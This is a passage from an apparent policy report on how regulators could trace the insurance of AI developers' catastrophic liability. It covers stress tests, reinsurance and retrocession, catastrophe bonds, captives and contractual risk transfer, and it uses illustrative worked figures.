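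The template has no category for AI. An insurer would include a developer's policy only if it provided cyber cover, and would then combine it with other customers' policies under the same product. It would leave out a professional liability policy without cyber cover. The EU's experience is still a useful precedent for timing, since supervisors there discussed silent cyber cover for several years before insurers filed the first templates.

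An older EU form, S.21.02, is much closer to what a government would need. It covers an insurer's largest individual risks, and the PRA's top-twenty form is derived from it. For each risk, the insurer gives the name of the company it concerns, the sum insured, the policyholder's deductible, the amount it has reinsured and the amount it keeps. If the developer's policy appeared on the form, a supervisor would know who was insuring it and for how much, before and after reinsurance, without asking any new questions.

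The form's ranking can leave out an AI developer's policy, because a large insurer can easily have twenty other risks, such as factories and ships, on which it keeps more than $28 million. Supervisors could fix this by requiring insurers to report every policy for a developer of advanced AI, whatever its size. There are few such developers, so this would add only a handful of rows.

### The PRA's 2026 stress test

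In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) ran its most ambitious test of general insurers so far, the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test (DyGIST). Over three weeks it released news of several disasters in stages, and insurers had to revise their estimates as they would in a real crisis. According to the PRA's *Update on 2026 DyGIST*, 25 major insurers took part, including the Lloyd's market, and the firms the PRA invited wrote more than 80% of the general insurance premiums it regulates.

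The five scenarios were a hurricane, an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, a British windstorm, a fall in financial markets and a cyberattack on manufacturers, according to *Final inject completes the PRA DyGIST exercise* (Lister, 2026). AI appears only as a tool for criminals. The PRA's background text attributed part of a rise in cyberattacks to AI techniques for finding targets and deceiving people, according to *PRA DyGIST 2026 Response Center*, a page by the cyber risk modelling company CyberCube. In the cyberattack scenario, attackers used AI to help them break into a software supplier and send its customers an update containing ransomware.

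No one sued an AI developer in any of the five. CyberCube advised its clients to concentrate more on the costs of stopped production and restoring systems than on liability. But in the cyberattack, as in an AI accumulation event, a single supplier passed a fault to many businesses with different insurers. The difficulties insurers had with it would probably be worse with AI.

One difficulty was finding the affected policies. CyberCube warned that a large company might own factories even though its industry code did not show this. The PRA found that several insurers struggled to get enough detail about their customers' technology and suppliers (Business Quarter, *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies*, 2026). Hughes's *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (2026) also highlights the weakness of the cyber data. An insurer that doesn't know which software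 its customers run is unlikely to know which AI model that software uses.

CyberCube asked whether policy wording would cover a manufacturer that had shut down as a precaution, without being infected. After an AI failure, many businesses might switch off the same model as a precaution, and their insurers would face that question on thousands of policies. Insurers' cyber estimates varied considerably and relied heavily on judgement.

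The PRA published its results on 23 November. No insurer fell below its required capital. The market downturn reduced the sector's capital the most, from 183% of the requirement to 158%. Lloyd's welcomed the findings in *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test highlights the resilience of the Lloyd's market* (2026). The Bank of England was more careful, emphasising that it designed the exercise mainly to test how insurers manage a crisis and plan their recovery.

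Reinsurance absorbed about 72% of the gross insured losses. At that rate, the ten syndicates in the example would keep $196 million of their $700 million loss and pass on $504 million. No single reinsurer would have owed more than 10% of the participants' gross losses from any one event. That is reassuring for the disasters tested, but less so for AI liability, because few reinsurers offer large amounts of cover for it.

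Some insurers were relying on reinsurance that they shared with sister companies, which can make a market look safer than it is. If two companies each expect $100 million from a contract that pays no more than $100 million in total, their returns together show $200 million of protection. Business Quarter reports that the PRA was unsure how much reinsurance would be available if several companies in a group had losses at once.

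The PRA has no plans for another general insurance stress test before 2029, although it expects insurers to run similar exercises themselves. Trout and colleagues want the PRA to develop AI catastrophe scenarios, as the House of Commons Treasury Committee has also urged. They want each scenario to define the event, estimate the probable maximum loss and the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year loss, and show when reinsurance would start to pay. If the PRA waits for its next full test, insurers will renew their policies for at least two more years without one. Lloyd's could move sooner, because it is already replacing its cyber scenarios. It began work on four new ones in late 2025 and asked syndicates to try them alongside the old ones during 2026. Turk has invited the market to push Lloyd's further on these, and one of them could feature a defective AI model.

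### Adding up the answers

A supervisor that has collected every return must still add them up without double counting. In the example, the ten syndicates report $700 million, their reinsurers report $420 million, and the companies that reinsure those reinsurers report $105 million. These figures add up to $1,225 million, but the developer can collect only $700 million from this layer.

The supervisor can avoid this in two ways. It can count only the policies sold to the developer, which gives $700 million. Or it can count what each company keeps after its own reinsurance: $280 million, $315 million and $105 million, which also adds up to $700 million. The second method shows who bears the loss, but it works only if every company reports. If the reinsurers were all abroad and filed nothing with the PRA, the total would be $280 million, leaving out 60% of the cover.

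Double counting can happen inside Lloyd's too, because syndicates reinsure one another. Most of the new risk codes apply to both insurance and reinsurance. If Lloyd's created an AI liability code that also covered both, it would have to separate them before publishing a total.

The developer's customers add much more uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 of them have liability policies with limits of $5 million each, $5 billion in all, and one model failure harms the customers of all 1,000. If 20% of the policies pay their full limits, insurers owe $1 billion. If 80% do, they owe $4 billion. Adding the developer's $700 million layer brings the total to between $1.7 billion and $4.7 billion. That $3 billion range is more than four times the size of the layer, so even a perfect record of the developer's own insurance would leave most of the uncertainty about the total.

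The reason a policy might not pay also matters. Suppose each of the 1,000 policies has an even chance of paying. If the chances are independent, because every policy has its own wording and every customer its own facts, the total has a 95% chance of falling within about $160 million of $2.5 billion. If all 1,000 use the same ambiguous clause, a single appeal court ruling could decide every claim, and insurers would owe either nothing or $5 billion. The average loss is $2.5 billion in both cases, so reporting only the average would hide the difference. Supervisors would therefore want the combined limits of all policies that share a wording, which insurers can add up without guessing how a court would rule.

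Some insurers now exclude losses caused by a failure of the AI model that a customer's software relies on. These exclusions should move the answer towards the 20% end. But Trout and colleagues warn that without good technical records, often nobody can tell whether a loss came from the model or from the way the customer had set it up. Insurers could then face 1,000 separate disputes about what caused each loss, instead of a shared uncertainty about wording.

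Even the $1 billion to $4 billion may not all be additional. If a blackout victim recovers damages from a power company that used the model, the power company's insurer can often sue the developer to recover what it paid. The developer's own insurers might then pay for part of the same harm. A supervisor that added the two amounts would correctly estimate what insurers could have to pay out at first but overestimate their final losses. To avoid that overestimate, a scenario would have to specify which victims sue the developer, which sue its customers, and which claims insurers later pass on.

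## Following the risk into reinsurance, offshore companies and catastrophe bonds

The ten insurers in the example pass $420 million of their $700 million layer to reinsurers, who pass on $105 million of that. To see how far a regulator could follow this risk abroad, suppose the ten insurers are US companies instead of Lloyd's syndicates, and all their reinsurers are in Bermuda.

| Who has promised to pay | Amount ($m) | What they know about the developer | What the insurers' state regulators can see |
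|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US insurers | 700 | Its name, policy and application | All of it, on request |
| Bermuda reinsurers | 420 | Often only that the insurers cover some large technology companies | The reinsurers' names, the balances they owe and, on request, the contracts |
| The reinsurers' own reinsurers | 105 | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

### How the developer's name drops out

When an insurer renews a treaty on a whole class of business, it typically sends reinsurers a summary of the portfolio's premiums, past losses and number of policies in each size band. The developer's $70 million policy might appear there as one of 30 liability policies with limits between $50 million and $100 million. The reinsurer prices the portfolio as a whole and may never ask who the 30 customers are.

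Retrocession removes even that detail. A Bermuda reinsurer might have treaties with dozens of insurers and buy one contract to cover large losses on all of them. The company selling that contract sees only totals for the reinsurer's business and can't pick out a single policy.

If the ten insurers had bought facultative reinsurance for this one policy, the Bermuda reinsurers would know the developer's name and the limit. They would probably still retrocede the risk under a treaty, so their own reinsurers would not know the name.

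The terms of a reinsurance contract can be as hard to establish as the names of the parties. *Cascading Losses in Reinsurance Networks* (Klages-Mundt and Minca, 2018) reports that some reinsurance "contracts" are only agreements to settle the terms later, so even the two parties don't know them. The paper concludes that in many cases nobody, including regulators, can observe the whole network.

State regulators can find the reinsurers' names in Schedule F and get the treaties through an examination, but they usually can't trace the risk once a reinsurer passes it on through retrocession. The states license neither party to the retrocession contract, and the US insurers normally have no copy.

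### Conditions on foreign reinsurers

States do have some influence over the Bermuda reinsurers through the US insurers' accounts. An insurer that gets "credit" for its reinsurance can subtract what the reinsurer owes from its own liabilities. After the disaster, each of the ten insurers would show a net liability of $28 million with credit and $70 million without it. Insurers therefore want reinsurers that meet the states' conditions for credit. NAIC's *Credit for Reinsurance Model Regulation* (2019) provides several ways to qualify, including a state licence, a trust fund, and a head office in a "reciprocal jurisdiction".

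For decades, the main condition for an insurer to take credit for reinsurance from an unlicensed foreign reinsurer was that the reinsurer leave collateral in the United States to back that credit. Collateral protects the insurer after a disaster but gives a regulator little information beforehand. Before any loss, the credit on this policy consists mainly of premium for the rest of the year. At the invented price in the earlier example, the reinsurers collect $8.4 million a year, so before a loss they would post at most $8.4 million against a possible bill of $420 million.

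Many foreign reinsurers no longer have to post collateral. The United States signed a "covered agreement" on insurance supervision with the EU in 2017 and a similar one with the UK in December 2018. In 2019, according to the NAIC, state regulators revised their model rules to drop the collateral requirement for qualifying reinsurers from countries with such an agreement. They offered the same treatment to some other countries, and Bermuda, Japan and Switzerland have had it since 2020. The preamble to the *Bilateral Agreement Between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (2018) justifies the change on the grounds that British rules, together with the agreement's own requirements, protect American policyholders to a consistent standard.

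In return, each of these reinsurers must report how much business it has taken from each insurer, how much it has ceded to others, and what its own reinsurers owe it, under the NAIC's 2020 checklist. These figures are the closest a state gets to seeing retrocession. A regulator could learn that a Bermuda reinsurer had passed on a quarter of its business, but not that the quarter included $105 million of an AI developer's liability. Regulators collect the figures to judge whether the reinsurer pays claims promptly. Under the *Uniform Checklist for Reciprocal Jurisdiction Reinsurers* (2026), one "lead state" gathers the documents and the others can rely on its decision, so adding a new question through that state would be quickest.

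The covered agreements limit what states can ask about the rest of a foreign group. The National Law Review's *US and European Union Sign Pending Bilateral Agreement* explains that each side leaves supervision of a worldwide insurance group to the group's home regulator. A state can still seek information about an EU group when it sees a serious threat to policyholders, financial stability or the payment of claims. A possible $100 billion AI loss might meet that test, but a general interest in one developer's insurance tower would not. The NAIC's *Credit for Reinsurance Model Brief* (2021) notes that non-EU countries with similar treatment have likewise agreed to recognise the states' approach to supervising American groups.

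The agreements also cover information sharing. The *Bilateral Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* has an article on exchanging information and a model memorandum for supervisors to use. But the agreement only encourages supervisors to cooperate, so a state regulator that requests information has no right to receive it.

### Asking Bermuda

The Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA), which supervises reinsurers based there, knows far more about them than the states do. Large commercial reinsurers send it audited accounts, a detailed capital return, an assessment of their own risks and information about their main reinsurers. They also estimate their losses, before and after reinsurance, in a set of standard disaster scenarios, most of them natural.

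The public can read the large companies' accounts and annual reports on their financial condition. The BMA publishes the disaster results only as market totals and has published similar totals for cyber insurance. It is not known to collect a figure for AI liability, so it might have to order reinsurers to produce one before it could share anything useful.

Supervisors share information mainly through a multilateral memorandum run by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which the BMA has signed. A signatory can ask another for confidential information if it has a genuine supervisory purpose and will keep the answer secret. The memorandum is not a treaty, and a signatory can refuse. US states have given it some force by tying it to reinsurance credit. Under Indiana's rule, *760 Ind. Admin. Code 1-56-7.8*, one condition for certain foreign reinsurers is written confirmation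 that their home regulator will share information about insurers and their affiliates through this memorandum or a similar one.

The state would do better to collect the ten insurers' treaties first and then ask the BMA what retrocession protects those contracts, a question the reinsurers could answer. Asking the BMA which Bermuda companies had reinsured a particular developer would probably fail, because the BMA's returns would not name the developer and the reinsurers might not find the name in their own files. If the retrocession came from Switzerland, the state would also need the Swiss supervisor's help.

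Supervisors also meet in colleges, one for each large international insurance group. The group's home supervisor runs the college, and supervisors of its companies elsewhere attend. If one of the Bermuda reinsurers also owned a US insurer, that insurer's state regulator could use the college to ask how much AI liability the whole group had accumulated. However, a college covers only one group, and reinsurers often retrocede risk to companies outside their own.

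### When the risk comes back

Nobody in the chain would necessarily notice if some of the risk returned to the insurers that had passed it on. Suppose the reinsurers buy their $105 million of retrocession from the same ten insurers, whose treaties cover this business as well. The insurers receive a new claim for $105 million and pass on 60% of it. The reinsurers send back a quarter of that, and so on. Each round is 15% as large as the one before, so the insurers' gross claims come to

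700 × (1 + 0.15 + 0.15² + …) = 700 ÷ 0.85 ≈ $824 million.

They end up bearing $329 million instead of the $280 million they expected. The amount passed around the loop shrinks quickly because every company keeps a percentage of each claim.

With excess-of-loss reinsurance, a loss passed around a loop of insurers need not shrink, because once a company has paid a fixed first amount, it passes on the rest in full. This happened in London in the late 1980s. *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market*, a history of the episode by the economist Bain, gives an example in which two insurers each keep the first $1 million of a loss and buy the next $9 million of cover from the other.

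Insurer A has bought enough cover from B for a $10 million claim. A customer claims $3 million from A, which bears the first $1 million itself and claims the other $2 million from B. B also bears $1 million and claims the remaining $1 million from A. A has already borne its $1 million, so it claims the full amount back from B, and they pass the same $1 million back and forth until A's cover runs out. By then A has paid $11 million in claims and B has paid $9 million. After recoveries, A has lost $2 million and B $1 million.

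A small increase in the insured loss can more than double total claims. In Bain's larger model, 200 insurers cover an oil rig for $1.2 billion and reinsure one another, with some reinsurance from outsiders. An insured loss of $300 million produces $600 million of claims in total, while a loss of $301 million produces just over $1.3 billion. The total jumps because the outsiders' cover has run out and the remaining claims circulate among the 200 insurers.

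In July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea. CMS Law-Now's *Oil on troubled waters* (2004) puts the loss to the original insurers at about $1.5 billion and the resulting losses in the retrocession market at an estimated $15 billion. Most of the $15 billion was the same loss counted again each time it was passed on, so the figure overstates the damage, which was still severe. Bain cites an estimate that certain Lloyd's syndicates lost some £3.5 billion on this kind of business in 1989–92. Lloyd's bore about 55% of the Piper Alpha loss, and Bain considers its share of the period's disasters well above its normal share of catastrophe business. Bell (2014), in *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral*, calls the spiral's unwinding a key factor in the crisis at Lloyd's in the early 1990s.

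Some specialist underwriters did not know in 1987 that the spiral existed, according to evidence from the later litigation quoted by Bain. Others treated the highest layers as almost free of risk and sold them too cheaply. The Insurance Museum says Lloyd's did little, if any, monitoring of what syndicates could owe. Even afterwards, it was hard to establish who owed what. Equitas, the company that took over Lloyd's old liabilities, relied on actuarial models to prove what one reinsurer owed it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The reinsurer objected that Equitas had to prove each sum syndicate by syndicate and contract by contract.

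Insurers have since cut back retrocession, and many believe spirals are over. Lloyd's also collects details of its syndicates' reinsurance contracts, which should help it find loops within its own market. Klages-Mundt and Minca are less confident. They built a model of the US reinsurance network from the premiums in 2012 Schedule F filings, filled in the missing contract terms with industry rules of thumb, and simulated a once-in-250-years disaster. When they changed the terms by only 2.5%, eight companies switched between surviving and defaulting, and when they changed them by 20%, 21 did.

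The researchers had to guess most of the terms, so the simulation can't show that the real market would have failed. But a government working from the same filings would have to guess them too, and small errors could lead it to misidentify which companies are insolvent.

Bain blames the London spiral partly on a shortage of companies outside London willing to take the risk, which kept it among those already exposed. AI liability has a similar shortage of willing companies. If a handful of reinsurers start covering AI catastrophes, they may well turn to one another when they want to reduce their exposure.

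### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers and reinsurers can also pass risk to investors outside the industry. The best-known way is a catastrophe bond, which works in four steps.

1. The company that wants protection, called the sponsor, signs a contract with a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to issue the bond.
2. The vehicle sells notes to investors and holds their money as collateral, usually in very safe assets.
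3. The sponsor pays a premium, which goes to the investors on top of what the collateral earns.
4. If a defined event, the trigger, occurs before the bond matures, the sponsor receives some or all of the collateral. Otherwise the investors get their money back.

The insurer Allianz, for example, bought three years of protection against European windstorms from Blue Sky Re, a vehicle in Ireland that issued a catastrophe bond. The bond pays when an index of the insurance industry's losses reaches a set level. Other bonds pay based on the sponsor's own losses or on a physical measurement such as a storm's air pressure. Governments can also sponsor these bonds. Jamaica received the full $150 million from its bond after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026).

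In late November 2026, investors held $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds, according to *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, a page on the trade news site Artemis. Sponsors generally sell these bonds privately. Many US offerings rely on an SEC rule that limits resale to institutions with at least $100 million in securities. These investors receive an offering document that describes the trigger, the estimated chance of loss and the collateral, but the sponsor doesn't have to publish it or register the bond with the SEC. The supervisor of the vehicle that issues the bond also learns about the deal. Bermuda, where many of these vehicles are based, registers them as special purpose insurers.

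Even specialists can miss important facts about a private bond. In 2026 Artemis reported that the insurer AXA XL had obtained $67.5 million of retrocession from a vehicle called Galileo Re. Artemis gave the price, said it had no more information, and assumed that the bond covered natural disasters, like AXA XL's earlier ones. A month later, Artemis' *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond* reported that the bond was the first catastrophe bond to cover US terrorism directly. Hurricanes and terrorism shared a single limit, so a bad hurricane could leave nothing for an attack. A lawyer quoted in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026) says more sponsors are now mixing risks like this, which makes the size of a bond a less reliable guide to the cover for any one risk.

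### Bonds for AI disasters

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggested that large AI incidents might lead to a catastrophe bond market. The most detailed plan is in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026). AI developers would sponsor the bonds themselves, and each would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on an independent index of its safety practices.

Reti and Weil estimate the price from an assumed expected loss of 2% a year. They expect investors to want another four to six times that because the risk is new and hard to model, for a total of 10–14% of the money at stake each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350–500 million of cover, at most a tenth of the $5 billion judgment in the example. Reti and Weil call this amount a starting point and think a legal mandate and growing confidence could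 raise it to $3–5 billion within years.

The cover would be expensive. AXA XL pays only 6% for its hurricane and terrorism bond, though that bond's expected loss is slightly higher, at 2.16%. At Reti and Weil's rates, replacing the example's $420 million of reinsurance with a bond would cost $42–59 million a year, while the ten insurers collect only $14 million for the whole layer at the invented price. Investors in a bond must put up the full $420 million, whereas a reinsurer can use the same capital to back many contracts that are unlikely to pay out together. Investors would also lose money when AI shares were probably falling, a risk that Reti and Weil suggest they could hedge by betting against technology stocks.

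The main obstacle is the trigger. A court judgment would measure the developer's liability accurately, but the case could take years, while the investors' money is tied up and the victims go unpaid. A physical measurement would be faster, but nobody has found one that tracks AI losses as wind speed tracks storm damage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that this is why AI catastrophe bonds have not developed, since a model outage or withdrawal may bear little relation to what insurers owe. Reti and Weil propose a compromise in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court decision releases it, though someone would still have to define the technical failure.

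Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini propose similar "AI Risk Bonds" for the misbehaviour of present-day systems. Each developer would write its own trigger before the sale, and investors would demand a higher return if the trigger was vague. This avoids the need for an agreed definition, but a government comparing two developers' bonds might find that they covered different events.

A bond could give a government a market price for the risk, which reinsurance rarely does. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody would buy the bond at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors disliked the trigger or didn't understand the product. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, doubt that the price would reveal much, because developers know so much more about their models than investors do. They also point out that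 catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

No AI liability bond appears in public reports. *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, published by Homeland Security News Wire in November 2026, describes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen that still treats capital-market tools for AI risk as a thing that could become important later. A small private deal could have gone unnoticed, as the terrorism cover in the Galileo bond did for a month, and Artemis warns that its public directory of deals will have omissions.

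Neither the bonds considered for AI data centres nor existing cyber bonds would normally pay an AI developer's legal damages. Insurers have considered data-centre bonds of up to $1 billion, but these would mainly cover natural disasters, according to *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* (Singh). Cyber bonds are more relevant to AI risk, because an attack carried out with AI might trigger them. The investment manager Man Group thinks their structure can withstand the turbulence caused by Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is capable of hacking, according to *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026).

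### Which is easier to see

A government would generally learn more from a catastrophe bond than from a treaty, provided it could get the offering document.

| Question | Reinsurance treaty | Catastrophe bond |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | A named reinsurer, which may have passed the risk on | A named vehicle, using money from investors who can sell their notes |
| How much? | The limit is in a private contract | The trade press often reports the size of the bond |
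| For what? | The wording is private and sometimes unsettled | The offering document defines the trigger |
| Can they pay? | It depends on the reinsurer's whole business | The vehicle holds collateral for the full limit |
| Whose liability? | The reinsurer may not know | Investors know if the developer is the sponsor, but perhaps not if an insurer is |

A state can demand the offering document from a US insurer that sponsors a bond, just as it can demand a reinsurance treaty. If an AI developer sponsored the bond, there might be no US insurer involved. The state would then have to request the document from the vehicle's supervisor abroad, or persuade the SEC to look for it in the files of the US fund managers it regulates, who would have received a copy before buying the notes.

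## Captives, self-insurance and contracts that are not insurance

Many contracts that could pay for an AI disaster involve no insurer, or only one that the developer owns. An insurance regulator's power over these contracts depends first on whether they count as insurance.

### When a contract is insurance

California defines insurance in typical terms, as a contract in which one party promises to compensate another for loss, damage or liability arising from an uncertain event. Read literally, that definition includes ordinary product warranties, so many courts ask whether taking on risk is the main purpose of the contract or incidental to selling something else. A developer that promises to cover its customers' copyright claims is mainly selling an AI model, so the promise is probably not insurance. A company that charged developers a fee to take over their liabilities would be selling insurance,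 whatever it called the contract.

Keeping one's own risk isn't insurance either, but it's less clear whether using a captive is. Microsoft owned a captive in Arizona called Cypress. When Washington State demanded tax on Cypress's premiums in 2018, Microsoft first replied that it was self-insuring, not buying insurance, according to *Microsoft's Captive Tax Issues Not Applicable in Most Other States*. The state's insurance commissioner treated Cypress as an insurer operating without a licence, and Cypress settled.

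Under a separate test in federal tax law, the risk must move to another company, and that company must pool it with other risks. A captive that insures only its parent generally fails this test. The $200 million policy in the example could therefore count as insurance under the law of the state that licensed the captive but not under federal tax law.

### A captive in Vermont

Suppose the developer's captive is in Vermont. The state had 707 captives at the end of 2025, the most in the world, according to *Vermont Department of Financial Regulation, Captive Insurance Division*.

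Vermont's insurance commissioner would have the $200 million limit on file before any disaster. The Vermont General Assembly's *Licensing; authority* requires a captive to submit its coverages, deductibles, limits and rates for approval before it gets a licence, and again if they change materially. The captive must also file evidence that its policyholders have adequate programmes to prevent losses, which for an AI developer could include its safety measures. Once licensed, it files a financial report every year, and the state examines it at least once every five years.

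The captive's ability to pay is less certain. Vermont law lets a captive with one owner start with $250,000 in capital, which is 1/800 of the policy in the example, although the commissioner can demand more. A captive can also lend money to its parent if the commissioner approves in writing. If the captive had lent the developer the $50 million it was supposed to keep, the developer would have to repay the loan before the captive could pay the claim. No state guaranty fund would cover a shortfall.

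The public can't read any of these filings. The commissioner can't publish them without the captive's written consent, except in official proceedings, and private plaintiffs can't make the commissioner testify about them. The commissioner may, but doesn't have to, share them with other regulators and with federal or foreign agencies that agree in writing to keep them secret and are legally bound to do so. Before asking for them, an official in California would also need to know that the developer had a captive and which state or country had licensed it.

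The limit on file doesn't show how much of the risk has left the developer's corporate group. In the example, the captive reinsured $150 million of its policy with an offshore company. How much of that risk left the group depends on who owns the offshore company and what else the developer has promised.

| Who reinsures $150 million of the $200 million policy | Leaves the group ($m) | Stays in the group ($m) |
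|---|---|---|
| An independent company | 150 | 50 |
| Another company that the developer owns | 0 | 200 |
| An independent company that the developer has promised to repay | 0, unless the developer can't repay | 200 |

In every case, the developer could truthfully say it has a $200 million policy. Vermont could find out who owned the reinsurer, but the promise to repay might be in a separate letter, which the captive never signed, between the developer and the reinsurer.

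Many captives buy no reinsurance for a catastrophe. The Federal Insurance Office found that only 11% of the captives that reported to the Treasury's terrorism programme in 2026 had reinsurance that would cover a certified attack. Captives as a group still reinsured a larger share of their risk than other insurers did, so a minority of them must buy a lot of it.

Captives also sell "deductible reimbursement" policies, which repay the owner for its deductible on another insurer's policy. These policies brought in about half of captives' premiums in the lines the programme covers. Most of that was for workers' compensation, but they still accounted for 35% of captives' premiums in "other liability", the line most likely to include an AI developer's policy. A similar policy could cover the developer's $100 million retention. The retention would then look insured, although the group would still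 bear all losses within it.

### Why tax reports on small captives would miss it

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, has concentrated on the smallest captives. In 2026 an insurer with annual premiums of $2.9 million or less can choose to pay tax only on its investment income if it meets certain ownership or diversification requirements. Some businesses used this option to shelter income, so in January 2025 the IRS issued rules requiring many of these captives, their owners and their advisers to report the arrangement. Captive owners and advisers have challenged the rules in court.

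Just under half of the captives in the Treasury's data are small enough to qualify for this tax treatment, but they collect only about 1.5% of the premiums. The developer's captive would probably be too large. A $200 million policy would cost $4 million a year at 2% of the limit, the price invented earlier for the $700 million layer, and a lower layer should cost more. Cypress collected more than $91 million from Microsoft between 2008 and 2018, or over $8 million a year, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Microsoft's captive insurer settles license, tax issues for $877K* (2018).

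A larger captive still files an ordinary tax return. The return shows its income and reserves but not its policy limits, which the IRS doesn't need to calculate the tax.

### Offshore captives and fronting insurers

A captive in Bermuda would instead report to the Bermuda Monetary Authority, which puts captives that insure only their owner in its most lightly regulated class and doesn't publish their accounts. A US developer that controlled a foreign captive would still have to send the IRS an annual return with the captive's income and balance sheet.

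Premiums paid to foreign insurers can also be subject to a federal excise tax of 4%, or 1% for reinsurance. At the invented price, the Vermont captive would pay the offshore company $3 million a year to take on $150 million of risk, and the tax would be $30,000. An official who saw that payment would have little reason to connect it to an AI catastrophe.

An offshore captive can open a licensed branch in Vermont, and the branch then has to file there. The Vermont General Assembly's *Confidentiality* extends the same secrecy to the branch's documents.

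A developer that needs a policy from a licensed insurer, which a customer's contract may require, can still use a captive through a "fronting" insurer. The fronting insurer issues the $200 million policy and reinsures all of it with the captive. It charges a fee and usually asks for collateral, because it owes the full claim if the captive fails. This obligation better protects victims, even if the developer's group expects to bear much of the loss.

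Fronting also leaves more evidence in public records, because the fronting insurer has to name the captive among its reinsurers in its annual statement. An outsider could find the captive there if they recognised its name, which may not include the parent's. Starbucks' captive, for example, is called Olympic Casualty. Fronting would also add to the double counting. For $200 million of cover, the fronting insurer would report $200 million, the captive another $200 million and the offshore reinsurer $150 million, for a total of $550 million.

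### A mutual owned by AI developers

AI developers could instead insure one another. Trout and colleagues suggest a not-for-profit mutual owned by the developers it insures, which would in effect be a captive with several parents. They expect its members to share good practices, pay for safety research and pressure careless members, because each would help pay for the others' accidents.

The proposed model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by US nuclear power companies. The precedent is imperfect because the mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of outages. People harmed by a nuclear accident claim under separate liability policies and the Price-Anderson scheme. Liability to outsiders is harder to predict than damage to a plant, and court cases can last for years.

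Suppose five developers own an AI mutual equally, and it pays $1 billion for a disaster that one of them caused. That developer bears $200 million as an owner, and the other four together bear $800 million. If the mutual has collected the money in advance, a supervisor can check that it is there. If it plans to bill its members afterwards, the payout depends on contributions from all five companies when the disaster may have hurt the whole industry. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to work with commercial insurers and reinsurers but don't expect them to supply most of the money.

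The mutual's legal form would determine which of its reports the public could read. One option is a risk retention group, a liability insurer owned by its policyholders. A 1986 federal law lets a group licensed in one state insure members in every other state, as long as it sends its accounts to each state where it operates. Vermont keeps captives' annual reports confidential, except those of risk retention groups.

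A government that helped set up the mutual could insist on this form. The published accounts would still not list each member's limit, but the supervisor could get all five developers' limits from one company.

### Insurance bought directly abroad

A developer can also buy a policy directly from a foreign insurer that has no US licence. Because no surplus lines broker is involved, nobody reports the sale to the state's insurance department, and the insurer may file nothing in the United States.

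A tax return may be the only record of the purchase that any US authority has. California charges the buyer 3% of the premium and collects it through the Franchise Tax Board, its income tax agency. If the developer bought the whole $700 million layer this way for $14 million a year, it would owe $420,000 a year in tax.

Washington's dispute with Microsoft shows how little a state may know about captive insurance. In 2018 Washington did not tax policies that companies bought directly from unlicensed insurers (Wright and Goldner 2018, *Microsoft Captive Insurer Ordered To Cease and Desist*). Captive International reported that a captive needed a fronting insurer to cover risks in the state legally. Microsoft's captive, Cypress, had none and settled for $876,820, including $573,905 in unpaid tax.

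At Washington's 2% rate, that tax corresponds to about $29 million of premium, less than a third of what Cypress had collected. The settlement apparently included only premium for risks located in the state, so even an accurate tax record can greatly understate a captive's business.

After the settlement, Washington's commissioner, Mike Kreidler, tried to identify every captive doing business in the state. He had to rely on the captives to report themselves, and he threatened fines that would rise every six months. About a year later, 16 had reported themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Tells Captives for Starbucks, Alaska Air to Stop Insuring Risk* (2019).

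Washington then passed a law in 2021 that gives it far more access. Washington State Legislature's *Captive Insurance* requires captives that insure companies based in the state to register, submit audited accounts and pay a 2% tax. The commissioner can subpoena them even if another state licensed them. They must also explain how they calculate Washington's share of their risk, according to Insurance Business' *Washington opens captive insurers to public utility districts, resets deadlines*. A similar law would give California a way to find and question any captive that OpenAI or Anthropic owns.

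Washington's captive tax doesn't apply to premiums a captive receives as a reinsurer, or to policies bought through a surplus lines broker. A captive that reinsures a fronting insurer could therefore report no taxable premium while carrying $200 million of risk. It would still have to file a form, because the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner requires one from every registered captive, including those that did no business in the state that year.

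### Promises between businesses

Developers, customers and investors also shift losses among themselves in ordinary commercial contracts, which no insurance regulator collects.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. AI developers commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. This shifts losses towards the developer, whose insurers may not cover them, because liability policies often exclude obligations the policyholder took on by contract.

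Liability caps leave losses with customers. A developer's standard terms might limit what a business customer can recover to one year's fees. The cap usually binds the customer's insurer too, because an insurer that sues to recover a claim it has paid generally has no better rights than its policyholder. In the example, one insurer paid $1 billion to 1,000 of the developer's customers. If each customer had paid the developer $100,000 in fees that year, the insurer could recover at most $100 million and would bear the other $900 million.

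The cap wouldn't stop a blackout victim who never signed the contract from suing the developer. Courts may also refuse to enforce a cap if the developer was grossly negligent.

A guarantee is a promise to pay if someone else doesn't. A parent company isn't normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, so a guarantee from a rich parent could be worth more to victims than all of the subsidiary's insurance. A guarantee from an outside investor brings in new money, but the investor will usually have the right to recover from the developer whatever it pays.

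### Credit lines, derivatives and cash

A credit line lets a developer borrow quickly after a disaster, but it doesn't transfer the loss, because the developer has to repay the loan. The bank can often refuse to lend if the developer has broken the loan's conditions, and a multibillion-dollar judgment might well put the developer in breach. A bank can also issue a letter of credit, which promises to pay a third party such as a fronting insurer. If the bank pays, it claims the money back from the developer.

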